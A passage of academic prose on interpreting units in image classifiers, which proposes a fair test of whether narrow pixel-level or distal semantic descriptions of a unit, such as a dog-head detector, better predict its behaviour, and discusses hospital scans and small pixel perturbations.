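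None of these results isolates a narrow description of an image unit and shows that it predicts better than a distal one. A fair test would compare two equally short descriptions of the same unit, both written before anyone collected the test pictures. For a dog-head unit, one description might be "dog heads" and the other an arrangement of dark spots, edges and fine strokes. The pictures would include dog heads without that arrangement, such as heads in deep shadow, and the same arrangement made from something else, such as buttons on a rug. Klotz and colleagues came close to this design with their edited photographs of birds, but they tested only labels for parts of the animal.

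The choice of test images could also decide in advance which description predicts better. For scans from another hospital, a narrow description can't be used to predict the classifier's output until somebody works out how the pixels in those scans differ. The label "pneumonia" is no use for predicting the effect of altering every pixel value in the original scans by up to 8/255, because the patients' lungs haven't changed.
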